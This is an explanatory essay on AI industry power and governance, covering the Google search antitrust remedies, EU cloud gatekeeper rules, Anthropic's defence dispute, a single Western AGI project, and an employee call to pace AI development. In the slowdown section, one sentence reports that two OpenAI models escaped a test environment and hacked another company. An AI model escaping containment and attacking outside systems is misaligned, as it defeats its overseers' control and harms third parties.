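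By November Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore withholds certain uses of the model rather than the whole model, which leaves less room for a hidden commercial advantage.

When a lab restricts a model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being cautious or protecting its own interests, because both motives lead to the same decision at first. They can learn more from how long the restriction lasts. If the lab kept withholding an ability after an open-weight model had matched it, safety would be only a small part of the reason.

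## Who can constrain or redirect these companies?

Courts and governments can change the rules and demand evidence of a lab's motives, which customers and rivals can only guess at. So far, courts and governments have mostly dealt with search and cloud computing, the older businesses that give large companies many of their advantages in AI.

### The Google search case

The US government sued Google in 2020 over its dominance of online search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had an illegal monopoly, which it protected with contracts that made it the default search engine on phones from Apple, Samsung and others. Google paid more than $20 billion a year for those deals, according to Nylen's *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search*.

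AI was not part of the original case, but by spring 2025, when Mehta held a second trial to decide remedies, chatbots had become a threat to search engines. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance into AI as much as he wanted to revive competition in search. His order covers any AI product for which answering questions on a wide variety of subjects is a main function. That includes Gemini but not the AI features in Gmail or Google Photos. The order also binds Google's sister companies, such as DeepMind, so Google can't avoid it by moving a product elsewhere in the group.

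The two sides disagreed about how strict the terms should be:

| Issue | What Google wanted | What Mehta ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling | Freedom to license Maps or YouTube only to partners that also distribute Gemini | No such conditions on any Google app |
| Unwritten conditions | A ban only on conditions in an agreement | A ban that also covers refusing to deal with a partner |
| Length of contracts | Several years, with a yearly right to leave | One year at most |
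| Rivals that receive data | Proof every year that they still plan to compete | The same |

Google argued that it had little power in the AI market and that Microsoft made similar deals for Copilot. Mehta saw no evidence about Microsoft's deals, and replied that he was trying to help rivals compete, not to keep Google on equal terms with them.

Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and records of how people use its results, and supply them with search results and advertisements. Mehta said OpenAI should have no trouble staying qualified. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let Google keep paying to be the default search engine because a ban would have hurt the companies it pays.

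The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. In late May Google still did not have to share any data, because the committee overseeing the process had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the rules for who qualifies, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least to deny AI companies access to the data. It says that these companies' products did not exist in the period the case covered and that the companies have succeeded without Google's help.

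Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that in November the committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results without using them for "grounding", which means giving a model search results to base its answers on. Such a limit would make the remedy much less valuable to OpenAI, because grounding is the most obvious use of search results in a chatbot.

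The appeals court will hear the case against Google in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*), more than six years after the case began. The states that sued alongside the federal government want the judges to ban Google from paying for default placement. They argue that without a ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

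So far the case has changed Google's contracts more than its rivals' resources. Mehta noted that his 2024 ruling had already influenced a recent agreement with Samsung over Gemini. Access to Google's data could matter more, but rivals could get it and still struggle to reach people whose phones open Google by default. The 1956 Bell decree likewise did little for competition where Bell still controlled the customers. Investors did not seem alarmed. By January 2026 Google's shares had risen 56% since Mehta announced his remedies, although much of the rise probably reflected its progress in AI.

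In a separate monopoly case, US judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break Google up, ruling in September 2026 that it did not have to sell its advertising exchange, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another judge dismissed a claim by consumers that Google's default deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. Anyone who claims that a dominant company has slowed AI down faces the same difficulty, because they need evidence about products that were never made.

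### Europe's rules for cloud companies

The European Union can impose obligations without first proving that a company broke the law. Its Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. In June 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure are gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

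AI was one of the Commission's reasons. It said that customers find it hard and expensive to leave Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, and that AI tools have become a "decisive factor" in which cloud they choose (The Brussels Times, *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*). AI is increasing demand for cloud services, and the two companies seem to get much of the increase. AWS replied that European customers have more choice and lower prices than ever, and that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud (ITPro, *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'*).

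Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring Google Cloud. The complaint is fair for AI, because although Google has the smallest cloud business of the three, it owns more AI chips than either of the others and has been gaining market share.

At the end of November the Commission was about to make both designations final, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The law limits how much a gatekeeper can favour its own products and requires it to let customers move their data and use other companies' services alongside its own. The two clouds would also face extra conditions, which the sources did not describe. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply, so customers are unlikely to notice much change before the middle of 2027.

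These rules could help a European business that uses Claude through AWS move to another cloud. They would do less for Anthropic, whose minimum payments to Amazon would stay the same even if moving became easier. They also don't affect Amazon's stake in Anthropic. American regulators have studied such stakes, most fully in a January 2025 report by Federal Trade Commission staff, but that report imposed no obligations.

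### The government as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and as large customers they can make demands without passing a law. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

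Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, which kept Anthropic out of defence contracts while the case continued.

Anthropic held to its two exceptions partly because it could afford to lose its defence contract, which was worth up to $200 million in total, little more than 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The department could risk the dispute too, because it had other labs to turn to. The supply-chain label was a more serious threat than losing the contract, because it could have discouraged other companies that work for the military from using Claude. A government that uses its security powers this way can punish a lab for being too cautious as easily as for being reckless.

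In October 2026 Trump announced a federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The choice of leader suggests the administration sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. Two months later, it is too early to judge whether the task force will constrain the companies or mainly help them compete with China.

### One national project or several?

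Some people who worry about security would go much further and merge Western work on AGI into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that this would probably do more harm than good.

A merger would pool a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used roughly three and a half times as much as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. By Greenblatt's formula for research progress, multiplying a lab's compute by that much would make its research about 1.8 times as fast, even with no more researchers.

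The first argument for a merger is that it would reduce racing. Competing labs have a reason to hurry and neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western rival to beat. Forethought thinks the benefit may be modest. Teams inside one project can race each other, governments could reduce racing by regulating several labs, and competition sometimes helps safety. For example, rival labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

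Pooling American compute could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. In an invented example where the United States is six months ahead and pooling adds three months, it could pause for up to nine months at the most dangerous point, between human-level and superintelligent AI, without falling behind. But if China responded by pooling its own compute and gained four months, the American lead would shrink to five months. Pausing might also be harder if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

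The security argument for merging the labs is that one organisation would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could instead protect each lab, or set strict security standards and let the labs pay to meet them. Forethought expects a merger to be better at preventing model theft by minor groups than by China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive.

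The main reason for its verdict is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing labs sell good models cheaply because they would otherwise lose customers, and they have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct. A single project would be under no such pressure. It would probably also work so closely with the government that the two were no longer separate centres of power.

Good design could reduce the danger. For example, the project might train and test the basic models, then share them with many private companies that would adapt and sell them. But whoever controlled the project could drop that policy once the project was powerful enough to ignore objections, whereas labs that compete for customers can't so easily decide to stop competing.

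Forethought also disputes the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs reduce the number of projects but not necessarily to one, because if revenue is more than twice the cost of development, a second project can cover its costs with half the market. For a world with several labs, it suggests ways to limit the leader's advantage:

- The leader would have to offer cheap access to models close to its best.
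- It would have to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.
- A central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable system.

The second measure would spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, so it would depend on how well buyers protected what they bought. All three measures would apply equally to a private company that pulled ahead without a merger.

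The verdict depends on judgements that others may not share. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control at under 10%. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much more likely, and expected a merger to prevent it, could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. They argued that automated research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results,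 and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. Meta declined to comment on it, although members of its senior staff had signed it.

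The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, not an immediate pause, and they disagreed about what the tools for doing so should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the lab Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

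Schulman's suggestion carries a legal risk. On 18 September a group of paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to Legal 500, the complaint relies on Amodei's public call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' endorsements of it. Endorsing an idea in public is not the same as making an agreement. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and fear of a lawsuit could discourage even a sensible pact, which is a practical reason to ask the government to take the lead.

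Slowing AI development would also affect which companies lead. If only the frontier labs slowed down, the makers of open-weight models could catch up. They were about four months behind in early 2026, so a pause of that length could be enough. If everyone slowed down equally, today's leaders would stay ahead for longer. A company may sincerely fear faster AI progress and still prefer rules that favor it, so the details of a proposal matter more than which companies sign it.

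The statement is not binding. Later in the year, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model, but that was one company's decision, which it could reverse at any time.

### Companies' influence over the rules

The companies also lobby the people who make the rules. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the federal government, compared with less than $2 million for OpenAI and less than $1 million for Anthropic. Most of Meta's lobbying was not about advanced AI, but a company with an established office in Washington can easily add AI to the subjects it lobbies on.

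Larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group started in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who prefer a single national policy to separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards. Meta set aside $65 million for state politics, where legislators had proposed many of the bills that worried the company.

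The industry's lobbying does not always succeed. In 2025 several large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 to 1. Election results are harder to interpret, because political groups tend to support candidates who were going to win anyway. A group can also affect a legislative vote without winning any races, if politicians avoid a subject for fear that the group will fund their opponents.

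The spending shows that AI companies do not all have the same political interests. Anthropic donated to the opponents of a group that OpenAI's president helped to fund. But both sides have far more money than most of the organisations that want to limit the whole industry.

### Smaller companies or fewer of them?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks that rules about conduct don't go far enough. In its report *Artificial Power*, it argues that AI is mainly a way for large technology companies to extend the power they already have. It says the belief that bigger models are better suits the companies that own the data centres, and that startups can't reach many customers without those companies. One of its examples is OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome if Google had to sell it.

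The institute wants governments to break up big companies, ban the most harmful uses of AI outright, and regulate systems from development to use. It also wants to stop the industry from evaluating itself, and it wants public investment so that other developers don't have to depend on private infrastructure. It considers organised workers the best protection against harmful uses of AI, since they can bargain over how their employers use it. It cites the chip designer Arm as evidence that preventing a merger can work, because Arm did well as an independent company after Nvidia failed to buy it.

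Anthropic's sales have since disproved the report's claim that AI lacked a consistent source of revenue. But strong sales make the report's argument about power more pressing, because they give the same companies more to spend. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment also support the institute's distrust of self-evaluation.

The opposite case is that a few large, visible companies are easier to regulate. Inspectors can visit five labs, and a government can find the data centres those labs need. If five labs wanted to slow down together, they would have to build trust between ten pairs of companies, compared with 1,225 pairs for 50 labs. Large companies also have reputations and assets to lose. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware a new algorithm would need, the alternative to a few large companies could be more groups than any regulator could monitor.

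A highly visible company is easier to watch, but not necessarily easier to redirect. Google was already highly visible in 2020, and it could still afford to contest every clause of Judge Mehta's order. A regulator that oversees only a few companies may also come to rely on them for information and expertise. Breaking up companies also carries risks, since more independent frontier labs could mean more racing and more places from which somebody could steal a dangerous model.

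The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem if governments deal with labs and their suppliers separately. Most of the safety case for having few companies concerns the labs that train frontier models, whereas much of the AI Now Institute's case concerns the companies that own the computers, control access to customers and hold shares in the labs. For example, making Google sell its stake in Anthropic would weaken its influence over a rival without creating another frontier lab to inspect.
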